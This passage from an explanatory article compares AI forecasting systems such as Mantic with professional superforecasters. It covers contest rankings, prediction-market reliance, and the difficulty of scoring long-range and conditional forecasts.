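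For Mantic alone, the evidence is weaker. In spring 2026 it came fourth among 173 bots, but in Metaculus's combined ranking of individual bots and professionals it was 19th, below all ten professionals. The individual scores are noisy, and Mantic's range overlaps with most of the professionals' ranges, but the ranking still suggests that Mantic was weaker than they were. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

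The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but when the bots won, they often won by a larger margin. The bots were ahead on questions with numerical answers and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, though the comparison included only 21 numerical questions.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a similar result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. However, the institute had last collected human forecasts in 2024, and it has to adjust for people and machines answering different questions. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

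### Markets, distant dates and "what if" questions

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, did not accept the July result. In *Not So Fast*, its staff argue that AI systems rely on prediction markets and so have to change their forecasts when the market moves, even if it is overreacting. They cite a case in which their own forecasters barely changed their view of the Federal Reserve and were right. They also say they have not seen AI equal their forecasters in work for clients, though they admit the sample is small.

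One case from a company with a product to defend is weak evidence, but markets do make it harder to judge AI forecasters. The price in a heavily traded market already combines what many people know, so a system that looks up the price and repeats it will seem accurate without adding anything. Trading profits would be better evidence that a system adds something. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander reports meeting one founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the Kalshi market in seven months, and another who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. He believes them, but founders who lost money have less reason to talk about it at a conference, and neither story is evidence about Mantic.

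Mantic's team say their system matters most where there is no prediction market. They count only about 1,000 interesting global issues on the large markets, a tiny part of what a company or ministry might want to know. Without a market, the system can't simply copy the market price, but customers also have no price to check its forecasts against.

Forecasts of distant events are harder to test. A forecast for 2036 can't be scored until 2036, and backtesting offers little help, because a fair test of a ten-year forecast would need a capable language model that knew nothing about the past ten years. Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian version of a report in The Economist, raises the question of whether some limits on prediction apply to people and AI alike. Contest questions usually resolve within months, which is too soon to settle this.

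Good forecasters have done badly at predicting progress in AI, even over short periods. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. He counts this among a series of forecasts that underestimated the speed of AI progress. Anyone using AI forecasting systems to plan AI policy would therefore be relying on them in an area where their record is poor.

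Conditional questions, about what will happen if something else happens first, are the hardest to check and the ones decision makers most need. As de Neufville says, the probability of a single event does not tell anyone what to do about it. Mantic used its cheap November model to make 100,000 conditional forecasts, covering the 2027 revenue and earnings per share of every company in the S&P 500 under 50 scenarios. It forecast each figure both for the case where the scenario happens and for the case where it doesn't, so at most half of the forecasts can ever be scored. Mantic tested the model's accuracy on 200 ordinary numerical questions, so that result does not show how good the conditional forecasts are.

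There is some reason for doubt, because the Forecasting Research Institute found, about a year before Alexander wrote, that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The models have since improved, but the experts Alexander spoke to still thought they were worse at conditional questions than the best superforecasters.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Alexander's example is a forecast that the economy will do worse if the Democrats win an election. This could be correct because voters already suffering from a bad economy are more likely to vote out the Republicans, so it would not show that electing Democrats harms the economy. A forecaster can try to separate causation from correlation by adding other facts to the condition, such as the state of the economy before the vote. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, which is far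 too many for a human team to forecast but feasible for an AI system.

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute have found a way to test such answers in Freeciv, a computer strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it again, which nobody can do with an election. The game is much simpler than the real world, but it lets them measure how much accuracy falls between ordinary, conditional and causal questions. The institute is also preparing a separate test of conditional forecasts, with results due in a few months.
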